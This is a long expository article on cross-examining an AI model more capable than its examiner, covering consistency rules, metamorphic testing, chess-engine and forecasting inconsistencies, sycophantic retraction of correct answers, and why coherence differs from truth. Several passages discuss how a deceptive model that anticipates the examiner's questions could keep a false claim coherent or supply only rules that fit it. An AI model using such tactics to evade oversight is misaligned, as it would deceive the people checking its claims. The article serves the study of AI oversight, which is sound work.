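# Cross-examining an AI model that knows more than its examiner

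## The examiner, the examined model and the gap between them

Cross-examining an AI model means asking it further questions about a claim it has made, to find answers that conflict with the claim or with each other. The term comes from the law courts, where a lawyer who did not see the events can still find contradictions in a witness's account by comparing the answers. The examiner, who may be a person or a second model, questions the model that made the claim, called the examined model, and judges its answers. In *LM vs LM*, Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023) had one language model question another about trivia in this way. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) looked for contradictions in the judgments of chess engines that play better than any human.

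Cross-examination is appealing because the examiner needs little expertise. A person can see that two answers conflict without knowing which is wrong. This now matters in practice because models produce results that very few people can check.

### A claim the examiner cannot check

Multiplying two matrices (square tables of numbers) is one of the basic operations of computing. For tables with n rows and n columns, the schoolbook method takes about n³ arithmetic operations. Volker Strassen showed in 1969 that about n^2.81 are enough, and by 2024 other researchers had lowered the exponent to 2.371055. It cannot fall below 2, since the result alone has n² entries. In November 2026 OpenAI published a manuscript by an unnamed internal model, claiming that the exact exponent is 9/4, or 2.25, and thus that no method can have a lower one. According to the Russian news report *OpenAI заявила, что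 нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), nobody had announced an independent review of the proof when it came out.

An examiner with no mathematical training beyond school algebra might question the model. She would understand the sentence "the exponent is 2.25", but she could not judge the proof. It rests on the claim that, with faster matrix multiplication, a different problem (checking that no item occurs twice in any of several lists) would take impossibly little computation. What could she ask the model?

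She can rephrase the question and ask whether any method can multiply large matrices in about n^2.1 operations. If the claim is right, the answer has to be no. If the model says yes, either it has no settled answer or it took the two questions to be about different things. She learns little if it says no, because a model that misread the problem once can misread it the same way again.

She can ask about a consequence of the model's claim. She can learn from any textbook on the subject that inverting a matrix has the same exponent as multiplying two matrices, so she asks the model for the exponent of inversion. If it answers 2.3, its figures for inversion and multiplication disagree, so at least one is wrong. She can tell this without understanding any of the proof.

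She can also check a special case. According to the manuscript, any method needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications and divisions, rounded up. For two-by-two matrices that comes to 3, which is consistent with Strassen's method, which uses 7 multiplications. A result of 8 would have disproved the claim. But this is a weak test, because an exponent of 2.5 instead of 9/4 also gives 3, and the best method of 2024 had already ruled out 2.5.

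Or she can ask about the steps, such as which known result about the list problem the proof relies on and where that result appeared. Such questions can turn up a reference that does not exist, or a step that the summary and the proof state differently. An error in one step can undermine more than one paper. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew three of them within a day because a sign error had spoiled an argument in one and the other two depended on its construction.

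None of this takes special ingenuity. The examiner models of Cohen and colleagues generated rewordings, consequences, breakdowns into steps and requests for evidence, though they weren't given any of these in their instructions.

### Consistency rules, coherence and truth

The question about inversion worked because of a consistency rule, that is, a relation that the true answers to several questions must satisfy, whatever those answers are. Fluri and colleagues put it formally. Let x₁, …, xₙ be the questions and y₁, …, yₙ their true answers, which nobody needs to know. A consistency rule is a pair of conditions P and Q such that

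P(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Q(y₁, …, yₙ).

In the matrix case, P holds when one question asks for the exponent of multiplication and the other for the exponent of inversion, and Q requires the two answers to be equal. If P holds and the model's answers fail Q, at least one of the answers is false. The examiner only has to be able to check P and Q. In their everyday example, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup has to give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage, because no team can win the cup without doing so.

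Answers are coherent if they fit together without breaking any consistency rule. An answer is true if it agrees with the facts, regardless of how the model reached it or how well the model can defend it. Coherent answers can therefore be false. For example, "2.25 for multiplication, 2.25 for inversion" and "2.3 for multiplication, 2.3 for inversion" are each coherent, but the two pairs cannot both be true.

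This problem also arises in practice. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) turned a language model's written reasoning into a small program and tested whether the program predicted the model's answer after a quantity in the question was changed. A model that applies the same wrong procedure to both versions of the question passes this test. Of the 579 wrong pieces of reasoning that could be tested this way, 95 (16.4%) passed.

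To get from coherence to truth, the examiner needs an independent check, which is a fact or computation that she can verify without trusting the examined model. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* gives an example that also shows the limits of such a check. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden with a length of 855,597 units. Anyone with the map data could add up the distances and confirm that length. Researchers needed another fourteen months, and the equivalent of about 85 years of work by a single computer, to establish the harder claim that no shorter trip exists. The matrix claim is largely of this harder kind, since it is about every method that anyone could devise.

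The best independent check in mathematics at present is Lean, which OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes as a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof. But Lean checks the proof only against the statement someone typed in, which may not be the one the examiner cares about. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted a complete Lean certificate for 42% of the October results, but added that no one had yet confirmed that the formal statements match the original problems. The matrix manuscript also has a Lean version, but it covers methods that never divide, while the manuscript's theorem allows division.

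### The gap has three parts

The capability gap is how far the examined model exceeds the examiner. It is tempting to think of it as a single quantity, as if a model were simply so many steps ahead. For cross-examination that is too coarse, and it helps to take three things separately: whether the examiner can judge single answers, whether she can see what follows from them, and whether the model can predict her questions. (This is a working division, not an established one from the literature.)

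The first difficulty is judging answers. The examiner, with her school algebra, cannot tell whether 2.25 is right, but specialists run into the same trouble. *First Proof* (2026) is a set of ten research questions in mathematics. Its organisers already had the answers and kept them encrypted while others tried their models on the problems, yet they still struggled with what came back. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the team, remarks on "how difficult it can be to check the correctness of the results". Evidently, someone can know the right answer and still be unable to judge an argument for it.

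The gap in inference is less obvious and probably does more damage. In October 2026 OpenAI said that its model had proved the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns the behaviour of waves, in all dimensions. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* reports that, according to the company, this also settles the Kakeya conjecture, a problem about turning a needle in as little space as possible. Suppose the same model, answering a separate question, had said that the Kakeya conjecture fails in five dimensions. An expert would see at once that the two answers contradict each other. An examiner who does not know that the local smoothing conjecture implies the Kakeya conjecture would have no reason to connect them.

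The size of this gap depends partly on what the examiner thinks to look for. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) compared three sets of instructions for a model that checks reasoning for errors. One asked only whether there was an error, another defined three types of error, and the last told the model to look for a missing premise. The study concluded that what a verifier catches depends in part on whether its operator already suspects that type of error. This is a problem because the errors that most need catching are the ones nobody suspected.

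If the model can predict what the examiner will ask, it can choose its first answer with its later answers in mind. A fixed, published list of questions makes this easy. The *First Proof* questions were not public before their release, which ought to help, but secrecy is not complete protection, since Scientific American reported that a proof nearly identical to that of the ninth problem already existed.

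These parts of the gap can differ in size. A chess amateur can't tell whether a grandmaster's position is winning, but knows that swapping the two colours must leave its value unchanged, and Fluri and colleagues found a superhuman engine breaking this rule. Here the gap in judging is enormous, but there is no gap in inference for this one rule. Prediction plays no part, because the engine evaluates each board as it arrives and has no representation of who is asking or why.

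In a similar case from mathematics, OpenAI has claimed a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a certain family of logic problems takes exponentially long to solve. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider expressly declined to judge the proof, but he used the manuscript's parameters to work out how large an input must be before the new algorithm does anything new. On every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, a figure the manuscript does not give, even the version that achieves the main result just tries all the possibilities. This does not contradict OpenAI's claim, because the hypothesis concerns inputs of unlimited size, but it shows that someone can draw consequences from a claim without deciding whether it is true.

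The reverse is also possible in principle. A model that knows hardly more than its examiner, but was trained on her list of questions, has an advantage over her in prediction but in little else. An examiner who can look up every answer has little need for cross-examination. So the gap in judging is the reason to use the method, and the other two gaps largely determine whether it works.

### A mistake, a knowing falsehood and a badly defended truth

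What questioning exposes also depends on why the model made the claim. An honest mistake is a wrong answer from a model that has no better one. OpenAI ran an internal model on the *First Proof* problems. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that OpenAI first thought the attempt at problem 2 was likely correct, but came to believe it was incorrect after the official commentary and further analysis by others. Nothing in that account suggests that the model had a correct proof it didn't give. Mistakes like this are common and do not look like mistakes. Scientific American reported that when the *First Proof* organisers tried the problems on AI models, they got confident proofs for all ten, of which two were correct.

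A knowing falsehood is a wrong answer from a model that would give the right one in other circumstances, for instance to a different questioner or with nothing at stake. This definition rests on the model's behaviour and leaves open whether "knowing" means the same for a model as for a person. Knowing falsehoods and honest mistakes differ under questioning. A mistaken model answers each further question as well as it can, so its wrong claim may contradict one of its other answers, which are mostly right. A model that keeps up a falsehood has to adjust its other answers to fit. Fluri and colleagues suggest that consistency tests could one day detect lies, on the assumption that a model can stay consistent more easily when it is telling the truth. That assumption looks least safe where the model can predict the questions. Prediction matters much less for an honest mistake, since a mistaken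 model has no reason to prepare a defence.

In the remaining case, the claim is true but the model defends it badly. The questioning can then produce an apparent contradiction that leads the examiner to reject the true claim, which is a false alarm. Cohen and colleagues read 96 of their transcripts and found that in about 45% of the false alarms, the examined model had answered at least one question wrongly.

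OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, may be a larger example. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean version of the proof does not correspond to the accompanying paper. An examiner who compared the two would have good reason to object. But according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem, though not the one in the paper.

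A poor impression is weaker evidence still. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes two. When the writer asked another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, about the October papers, it called one of the prominent results "a serious hallucination". A senior colleague of his found a different paper so unintelligible that as a journal editor he would have rejected it. Either result might be false, but these reactions don't establish that.

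An examiner who relies on cross-examination therefore has to decide whether a failure shows that the claim is false or only that something in the model's answers is wrong. She also has to decide how much a pass should raise her confidence in the claim, since a consistent mistake or a well-prepared lie can also pass.

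## What a contradiction shows

If a model's answers break a consistency rule, at least one of them is wrong. The examiner usually can't tell which one, but she can often learn something about how large the error is and how much to doubt the original claim.

Take the World Cup example of Fluri and colleagues. Suppose a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the tournament and, when she asks separately, only a 40% chance of getting through the group stage. Perhaps the model overrates Argentina's chances of the title, perhaps it underrates the team's chances in the group, or perhaps both figures are off. To see how large the error must be, let w be the right probability of winning and g the right probability of surviving the group. Because g is at least as large as w,

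(0.5 − w) + (g − 0.4) = 0.1 + (g − w) ≥ 0.1.

The two errors add up to at least ten percentage points, so at least one of the figures is off by five points or more.

How much a contradiction should lower her confidence in the original claim depends on the answer that conflicts with it. Let p₁ be the probability she gave the claim beforehand and p₂ the probability she gave the other answer. If the two answers go wrong independently, and two wrong answers never happen to fit together, the claim's probability after a contradiction is

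p₁(1 − p₂) / (1 − p₁p₂).

Suppose the examiner thought a claim was 80% likely to be true before another of the model's answers contradicted it. If the other answer had been 95% likely to be true, the claim's probability drops to 17%. If the other answer had been only 50% likely to be true, the claim's probability drops to 67%. A contradiction is much stronger evidence against a claim when the other answer is almost certainly correct, so it helps to ask follow-up questions that the model is very likely to answer correctly.

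Some rules tie three or four answers together, so a violation shows only that at least one of them is wrong. A contradiction also doesn't show why an answer is wrong, because an honest mistake and a lie the model failed to keep consistent can produce the same pair of answers.

### Programs without an answer key

Software testers had this problem long before anyone questioned language models. They normally compare a program's output with the correct output, but for many programs nobody knows it. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) gives the example of a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. In a large network, it is very hard to check that no shorter route exists. But if every road runs both ways, the shortest distance from x to y must equal the shortest distance from y to x, so the tester can swap the two points, run the program again and compare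 the two distances.

They also describe a test that starts from the program's own answer. If the program returns a shortest route from c to a that passes through b, the tester runs it again to find the shortest distances from c to b and from b to a, which must add up to the original distance. In their example, these follow-up runs exposed a fault in one line of the program. The method is called "metamorphic" because it develops new test cases from old ones. A cross-examiner similarly builds her next question on the last answer. Chen and colleagues also recommend assuming that the program contains an error even when its output looks correct, which is sensible for an examiner too.

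Testers still use the method. *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (2026) calls it a prominent remedy for the "oracle problem", which is having no way to tell whether an output is right. In that work, the rules come from the program's specification, which states what the program should compute. A language model has no such specification for its answers about football or mathematics. Its examiner has to take her rules from the subject she is asking about, which is the main difficulty.

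### A chess engine far above human level

Chess is a good place to test the idea when the model is far more capable than its examiner. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that rates a position from −1 (the player to move loses) to 1 (the player to move wins), with 0 meaning a draw.

They checked four rules. If White and Black swap set-ups and everything else stays equivalent, the position keeps its value. If the board has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or reflecting it doesn't change the position's value, because only pawn moves and castling depend on direction. If a player has just one legal move, playing it cannot change who is winning. And if the engine has correctly found the best move, its rating of the position should stay almost the same after that move.

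Pawnless positions are rare in master games, so the researchers generated 200,000 of them at random. For each of the other rules, they used 400,000 positions from master games. The table gives the share of positions in which two ratings that should have matched differed by more than a given amount. A difference of 1 is the difference between a draw and a win.

| Rule | Positions | Over 0.05 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 | Over 0.75 |
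|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting the board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Playing the recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% | <0.01% |
| Exchanging White and Black | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | <0.01% | 0% |

Leela is consistent most of the time, but in about 180 of 200,000 positions (0.09%), just turning or flipping the board changed its rating by more than half a point. In the most striking failure, from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move, but its estimate fell to 0% once that move was made.

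The rule alone doesn't show whether the 68%, the recommendation or the 0% was wrong. In this case, the rook move gave White an opportunity to checkmate, so a player who can see the mate can tell independently that the recommended move was a blunder. The 68% might still have been right if Black had a better move.

Leela looks ahead by exploring possible continuations, and the researchers made it stronger by raising the amount of search eightfold, from 400 evaluated positions per decision to 3,200. Failures on the recommended-move rule became only 3 to 6.6 times rarer, depending on the threshold. The share of positions with differences above 0.05, for example, fell from 19.5% to 6.5%. With 3,200 evaluations, differences above 0.75 were too rare to appear in the sample.

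An examiner facing a strong model may therefore have to search for contradictions deliberately. Fluri and colleagues did this with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the positions where the engine's evaluations conflict most, combines and alters them, and repeats. They ran it on a version of Leela with 1,600 evaluations per decision. Differences above 0.75 appeared in 0.09% of the positions it tried, nine times the rate of random sampling, and a second run reached 0.2%. An outsider could use the algorithm because it needs no access to the engine's inner workings. But it needs tens of thousands of questions and a numerical answer to each, which few cross-examinations of a language model can provide.

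Consistency is also a poor measure of how good an engine is. The researchers tested two versions of Stockfish, another superhuman engine, one with a neural network and one with evaluation rules written by chess experts. They adjusted both until they played about as well as Leela. The neural version broke the colour-exchange rule by more than 0.5 in 0.9% of positions, compared with 0.2% for the handwritten version. There was slight evidence that the handwritten version was more consistent because of its much larger search, not its evaluation rules.

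Chess makes it unusually easy to prove such errors. The rules are exact, the answers are numbers, and the engine cannot misunderstand the question.

### Forecasts, bail decisions and newer tests

Fluri and colleagues also tested two language models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, on forecasts. Both models are long out of date, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but the rules apply to any forecaster. The probabilities of an event and of its opposite have to add up to one. Rewording the question should not change the forecast. Some quantities can only move in one direction, such as the men's 100-metre world record. The last rule was Bayes' rule,

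P(A | B) · P(B) = P(B | A) · P(A),

where P(A | B) is the probability of A if B happens.

They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and counted it as strong above 0.2. GPT-4 strongly violated the rule about opposites in 10.9% of cases, the rewording rule in 12.5%, the one-direction rule in 16.0% and Bayes' rule in 58.8%. GPT-3.5-turbo did worse on all four, with rates from 30.8% to 68.6%. The figures for Bayes' rule look worse than they are because the researchers scored that rule by the square root of the difference between its two sides, so any gap above 0.04 counted as strong.

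The researchers tried to repair one of these failures by telling GPT-4 to work out the opposite question first and answer both together. Strong violations of the rule about opposites fell from 10.9% to 2.9%. However, violations of the rewording rule rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and those of Bayes' rule from 58.8% to 68.6%. The researchers treat this as only a small piece of evidence, but it suggests that training a model to satisfy one known rule may not make its answers more consistent in general. Researchers later used actual outcomes to test whether consistent forecasters are also accurate.

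In another experiment, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. The researchers also wrote versions of each suspect with a better or worse criminal record and everything else unchanged. In 78 cases (5%), the model denied bail to the original suspect but granted it to a version with a worse record.

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) runs similar tests on ten later models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. A model first names the concept behind a benchmark question. Several tests then reuse that concept and check whether the model's later judgments agree with its first answer. The examiner again compares the model with itself, but on concepts rather than probabilities.

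### What the examiner still has to know

The examiner has to know a rule and know that it applies to her questions. In the shortest-route test, the distance from x to y may well differ from the distance from y to x if some roads are one-way. A tester who overlooked this would report a fault in a program that works correctly. Likewise, turning a chessboard round changes the position if there is a pawn on it. A good engine should then rate the two positions differently, and a tester who missed the pawn would mistake this for a fault.

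A rule may also not apply when people act on a forecast and change the outcome. For example, a trusted forecast that a bank will fail may lead customers to withdraw their money, making failure more likely. Two forecasts that seem to conflict could then both be right, each in the circumstances in which people learned of it. Fluri and colleagues say their framework does not currently cover such cases.

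An examiner who doesn't know the rules of a field can see a contradiction where there is none. Suppose she is questioning a model about the mathematics of spaces with infinitely many dimensions. The model tells her in one answer that a certain set is "closed and bounded" and in another that it is "not compact". She doesn't know whether these answers conflict, so she opens an introductory textbook and reads that a set is compact exactly when it is closed and bounded. She concludes that the model has contradicted itself. But both answers can be correct, because the textbook was describing ordinary space, and the equivalence fails in infinitely many dimensions. Learning the rule without its limits left her worse off than knowing no rule, because it led her to see a contradiction that isn't there.

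The examiner can still use plain logic. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) argues that tools based only on logical consistency work in any domain, although the logic it develops covers only factual questions with a limited number of possible answers. If the model says "yes" when she asks whether a set is compact and "yes" when she asks whether it is not compact, she can tell that it has contradicted itself without knowing what "compact" means.

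She can also ask the model for rules. Suppose she asks whether every closed and bounded set in this space is compact, and the model says yes. With its two earlier answers, she now has three statements, "all F are G", "this is F" and "this is not G", which cannot all be true. This proves that the model made an error, even though she doesn't understand the subject. But the false statement may be the rule itself, in which case she hasn't refuted the claim about the set. A model that is hiding something could also offer only rules that are consistent with its false claim.

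All of this assumes hard rules, which hold without exception, so any violation proves an error. Fluri and colleagues mostly kept to hard rules and accepted that they would find fewer errors. A soft rule holds only usually or roughly. Their recommended-move rule is slightly soft because even a perfect rating shifts a little as the game nears its end and uncertainty shrinks, so they ignored small differences. Other soft rules are much looser. For example, someone who has proved a theorem can usually work through a simple example of it, so if a model gives a proof but fails on the example, there is reason to suspect the proof, but the model hasn't contradicted itself.

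Most questions in an ordinary conversation rely on soft rules. Fluri and colleagues expect that as models improve and provable contradictions become rarer, examiners may have to use more soft rules and have people or trusted models check each suspected error. That makes it more important to know how often a correct answer looks like a contradiction.

### Chance, rewording and other false alarms

Apart from wrong answers to the follow-up questions, false alarms have several causes that have little to do with what the model knows.

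One cause is chance. Language models usually choose each word at random from a range of likely ones, so the same question can produce different answers. Fluri and colleagues measured this by asking the forecasting models the same question four times in the same words. Chance explained less than 20% of the strong violations they had found by rewording. They argue that when much is at stake, nobody should rely on a model that often contradicts itself by chance. That is reasonable, but a particular claim from an unreliable model may still be true. An examiner can separate chance from the effect of rewording by repeating her question a few times before she changes the wording.

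Rewording causes far more trouble. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-4.1, on reworded questions from two factual and two mathematical sets. The models always chose the most likely next word, which removed the effect of chance. Average accuracy typically changed by no more than five percentage points, but individual answers were much less stable. For some models, up to 23% of questions received a different grade (correct, incorrect or not attempted) when graded by the majority result across rewordings instead of the original wording. In up to 47% of the groups of equivalent questions, different wordings received different grades.

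An examiner mainly needs to know how often this happens to answers that were initially right. The next table shows that figure for GPT-4.1, along with the figure for questions the model had not answered correctly in their original wording.

| Question set | Conflicting grades, first answer correct | Conflicting grades, first answer not correct | Correct first answer lost by majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
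| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 33.9% | 42.1% | 11.3% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 22.7% | 54.2% | 5.8% |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 25.9% | 36.2% | 1.9% |

An examiner who rejected a claim whenever one rewording changed the grade would reject between 23% and 34% of the model's correct answers. She would reject far fewer if she went by the majority. The table also shows that a single conflict is weak evidence of error. On SimpleQA, conflicts were only about 1.2 times as common when the first answer was not correct as when it was. The true ratio is probably higher, because two different wrong answers received the same grade and so did not count as a conflict, but an examiner comparing the answers would notice the difference.

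Some of these conflicts arose because the rewording had changed the question. Faghih and colleagues filtered their rewordings automatically and then asked people to judge about 1,250 pairs. Agreement that both versions asked exactly the same thing ranged from 92% to 98%, depending on the question set. If each rewording has an 8% chance of changing the meaning, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of eight does so is 1 − 0.92⁸, or about 49%. Not every change of meaning changes the answer, but an examiner who looks for any conflict will pick up those that do.

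A stricter filter suggests how large the effect is. For the school word problems, the researchers kept only rewordings that a second model, GPT-5, also judged equivalent. The share of questions on which GPT-4.1's original answer differed from the majority fell from 3.1% to 2.0%. For GPT-4.1 mini it fell from 2.7% to 1.4%, while for the much weaker GPT-3.5 it stayed at about 13%. Faghih and colleagues fairly conclude that their main findings hold under the stricter filter, but between a third and a half of the disagreements disappeared for the two stronger models. The numbers are small (for GPT-4.1, about 30 questions became about 20), and the stricter filter also left fewer rewordings per question. Still, the pattern makes sense, because badly worded questions account for a larger share of apparent contradictions when a model makes fewer mistakes.

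Sometimes the examiner misreads the answer. In trial runs for *Room to Reconsider*, a study of multiple-choice questions, Lee (2026) found that software for extracting the chosen letter often picked up options that the model had only mentioned while reasoning. To guard against a related problem, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* excludes the rare cases in which the model did not follow the required format.

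### Correct answers given up under pressure

A question can also push a model into a contradiction. "Are you sure?" contains no new information, but a model may treat it as a sign that its answer was wrong. Researchers call the tendency to give in to a user "sycophancy". It is a problem for an examiner because her apparent doubt can lead the model to contradict a true claim.

Lee measured this on four small open models. After each answer, the user replied: "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When the models had room for a full reply, they abandoned between 3.6% and 19.7% of their right answers and corrected between 34% and 50% of their wrong ones. Let a be the share of first answers that were right, k the share of right answers the model abandons and c the share of wrong answers it corrects. The challenge changes accuracy by

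(1 − a)c − ak,

so it helps only if a is below c/(c + k). For Qwen3-4B on a broad set of exam questions, a was 66%, k was 13.6% and c was 43.2%. Accuracy rose by 5.7 points, and the break-even point was an accuracy of 76%.

In the same data, about 38% of the answers that switched between right and wrong had been right to begin with. A model that gave in and corrected itself at the same rates, but started with 95% of its answers right, would have few wrong answers to correct, so about 86% of these switches would be from right to wrong. If stronger models were as easy to sway as these small ones, an examiner who treated every retraction as an admission of error would mostly reject true claims.

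How easily models are swayed depends on the question. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) tested eight current models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, with their step-by-step reasoning switched off. The user insisted on a particular wrong answer three times in a row. On facts that are easy to check, the models adopted it in only 1.3% of conversations. On logic puzzles, they adopted it in 6.4% of conversations when a single clue was enough to refute it, but in 48.0% when refuting it took 12 or 16 clues.

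When most of these models gave in, they had not known the answer. Yang and colleagues found that models gave in during 3.5% of conversations about harder puzzles they could reliably solve, and 35.5% of conversations about harder puzzles they could not. When Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna reasoned at maximum effort, neither gave in on any puzzle or system of equations. The puzzle comparison covers only twelve hard puzzles, and the last result only two models. But the results suggest that pressure causes few false alarms when a model is well within its abilities and has time to think. The risk is greater for claims at the edge of what the model can do, such as a new proof, and those are also the claims that an examiner most needs to question.

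The two studies' rates cannot be combined directly, because Lee's user only expressed doubt, whereas the other study's user proposed an answer. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found that disputing an answer and stating an opinion produce almost unrelated rankings of models. It also criticises the usual practice of reporting how often a model changes its answer, because that figure mixes corrections with capitulations. *SPINE* (2026) partly addresses this by counting a collapse only if the model had stated the correct position first. An examiner who doesn't know the answers cannot apply that test, so she has to avoid provoking a collapse.

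The examiner can do a good deal about this through the way she asks. Yang and colleagues advise users to ask the question without suggesting an answer. Of the models' final concessions, 84% had begun right after the first push, so a single leading question can be enough. Emotional appeals and bad arguments had no more effect than plain repetition, so asking politely does not prevent the problem. She should also let the model write a full reply. Qwen3-4B corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers, but only 12.3% when it was limited to about 70 words. She should not mistake an apology for a retraction. Lee found that one model, OLMo-2 7B, opened 80% of its replies with a concession to the user but gave up only 19.7% of its right answers.

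## Why agreement among answers is not truth

An examiner who asks good questions and finds no contradiction still can't conclude that the model's answers are probably true. On most subjects, as with the exponent of matrix multiplication, there are many coherent sets of answers that are incompatible with one another, so at most one of them is true. If the examiner can't judge single answers, she can check only whether they fit together, and she can't tell from coherence alone which set, if any, is true.

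Coherentism is the theory that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together. If that were enough, two people with incompatible but equally coherent beliefs would both be justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* raises this objection, which philosophers call the alternative systems objection.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to deny a premise. An examiner with an independent check denies that she observes only coherence, and someone else might deny that coherent falsehoods are common in practice. The conclusion is also limited, because coherence could still make answers more likely to be true without being enough to identify the true ones.

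### A machine that multiplies by the wrong number

A small arithmetic example shows how complete the problem can be. Take arithmetic modulo 101, in which only the remainder after division by 101 counts, so 150 becomes 49. Someone claims that a machine multiplies any number by 7. In fact it multiplies by 3. The examiner cannot multiply, but she can add, and she knows that the machine's answers f(x) must satisfy

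f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y).

She enters 20, 30 and 50, and the machine returns 60, 90 and 49. These answers are consistent, since 60 + 90 = 150, which is 49 modulo 101. The correct answers, 39, 8 and 47, are consistent too. She can try every pair of numbers and never find a contradiction, because the machine multiplies by 3 instead of 7, and 3x + 3y = 3(x + y). But if she knows that seven times one is seven, she can enter 1 and see that the machine's answer, 3, is wrong.

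Her addition tests still ruled out nearly every possibility. There are about 10^202 ways to assign an answer to each of the 101 inputs, and only 101 of them, one for each multiplier from 0 to 100, pass every test. But 100 of those multipliers are wrong. Knowing the correct answer for a single input is enough to identify the right one, unless that input is 0, where every multiplier gives 0.

Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld proved that testing randomly chosen pairs is enough to show that a function is nearly linear, meaning that it nearly always obeys the addition rule. *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) states their theorem for strings of n bits. If a function passes the test on a random pair with probability at least 1 − ε, it agrees with some linear function on at least a fraction 1 − ε of all inputs. The theorem doesn't identify which of the 2^n linear functions it is.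 According to *Distribution-Free Testing of Linear Functions on R^n* (2019), the test also works for functions between any two finite groups, which covers arithmetic modulo 101. *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) describes the test as a preprocessing step in checking proofs, before other tests examine the particular linear function.

The addition rule becomes more useful once the examiner has a known value. Suppose the machine's builder expects her to enter 1 and makes the machine return 7 for it, but triple every other number. Checking her known value no longer exposes the machine. A random addition test catches it only about 3% of the time, so she would need about 100 tests for a 95% chance of catching it. But if she includes the number 1 in a test, she gets f(1) + f(20) = 7 + 60 = 67, whereas f(21) = 63. That one test is enough because the builder changed the answer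 for 1 without changing the other answers to match.

Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld also showed how to repair occasional errors in a nearly linear function, but the same repair can remove a correct answer. As *A Theory for Probabilistic Polynomial-Time Reasoning* (2026) explains, the tester finds the value at x by picking a random r and combining the answers at x + r and at r. In arithmetic modulo 101, that means computing f(x + r) − f(r). Suppose the machine triples every number except 50, for which it happens to give the right answer, 47. For 99 of the 101 choices of r, the repair returns 49. The repair restores the prevailing pattern whether or not that pattern is true, so an examiner who trusted it would replace the machine's one useful answer with a wrong one.

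### When falsehoods are hard to keep coherent

The machine is an easy case for the sceptic because a single number determines all its answers. The best objection to the argument is that facts about the real world are connected in so many ways that a false claim should sooner or later conflict with something.

For example, Paris is about 390 kilometres from Lyon in a straight line, Lyon is about 280 from Marseille, and Paris is about 660 from Marseille. If a model gives the first two distances correctly but puts Marseille 900 kilometres from Paris, an examiner who has never seen a map can tell something is wrong, because the route through Lyon is only 670 kilometres. To keep the 900, the model would have to change the other distances, and each change would affect the distances to still more cities.

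But suppose the model gives all its distances in miles and calls them kilometres. It now gives 242, 174 and 410. These are consistent with each other, and so will be every other distance the examiner asks for, because all of them are too small by the same factor. To detect the error, she needs one distance that she has measured herself.

Checking more rules does not necessarily help against an error of this kind. Suppose a machine multiplies any two numbers and then triples the result, so that 2 times 5 comes out as 30. Its answers don't depend on the order of the factors, or on how three factors are grouped, since each grouping applies the extra 3 twice. Its products also distribute over addition. It breaks only the rule that 1 times a number is that number, and that rule is really a set of known values.

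The objection is strongest when a false claim is an isolated error among mostly correct answers that the model did not derive from it. The examiner must also know the rules that connect them. An honest mistake about a well-documented city often meets these conditions. These conditions are less likely to hold for a new theory, where the model may derive everything else from the same mistaken assumption, or for a deceptive model that can work out which answers to change.

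### The problem of the Socratic questioner

Plato's Socrates faced the examiner's problem. *Socratic Method* (2009) says he sought out people with a reputation for wisdom, although he knew he had none himself. His method was the elenchus, a Greek word that Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Socrates (469–399 BC)* (1998) translates as "putting to the test" or "refutation". Someone states a thesis, and Socrates gets him to agree to several other statements that together contradict it.

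In Plato's *Laches*, for example, a general says that courage is endurance. He also agrees that courage is always admirable and that foolish endurance is not. These three statements cannot all be true. But the general could keep his definition and give up one of the other two, so why does Socrates treat the definition as the false one?

Gregory Vlastos called this "the problem of the elenchus" in a 1983 essay. Potter's *The Elenchus and Ineradicable Truth* explains Vlastos's point that Socrates needs both the thesis and the further statements to derive the contradiction. He has therefore proved only that the whole set is inconsistent.

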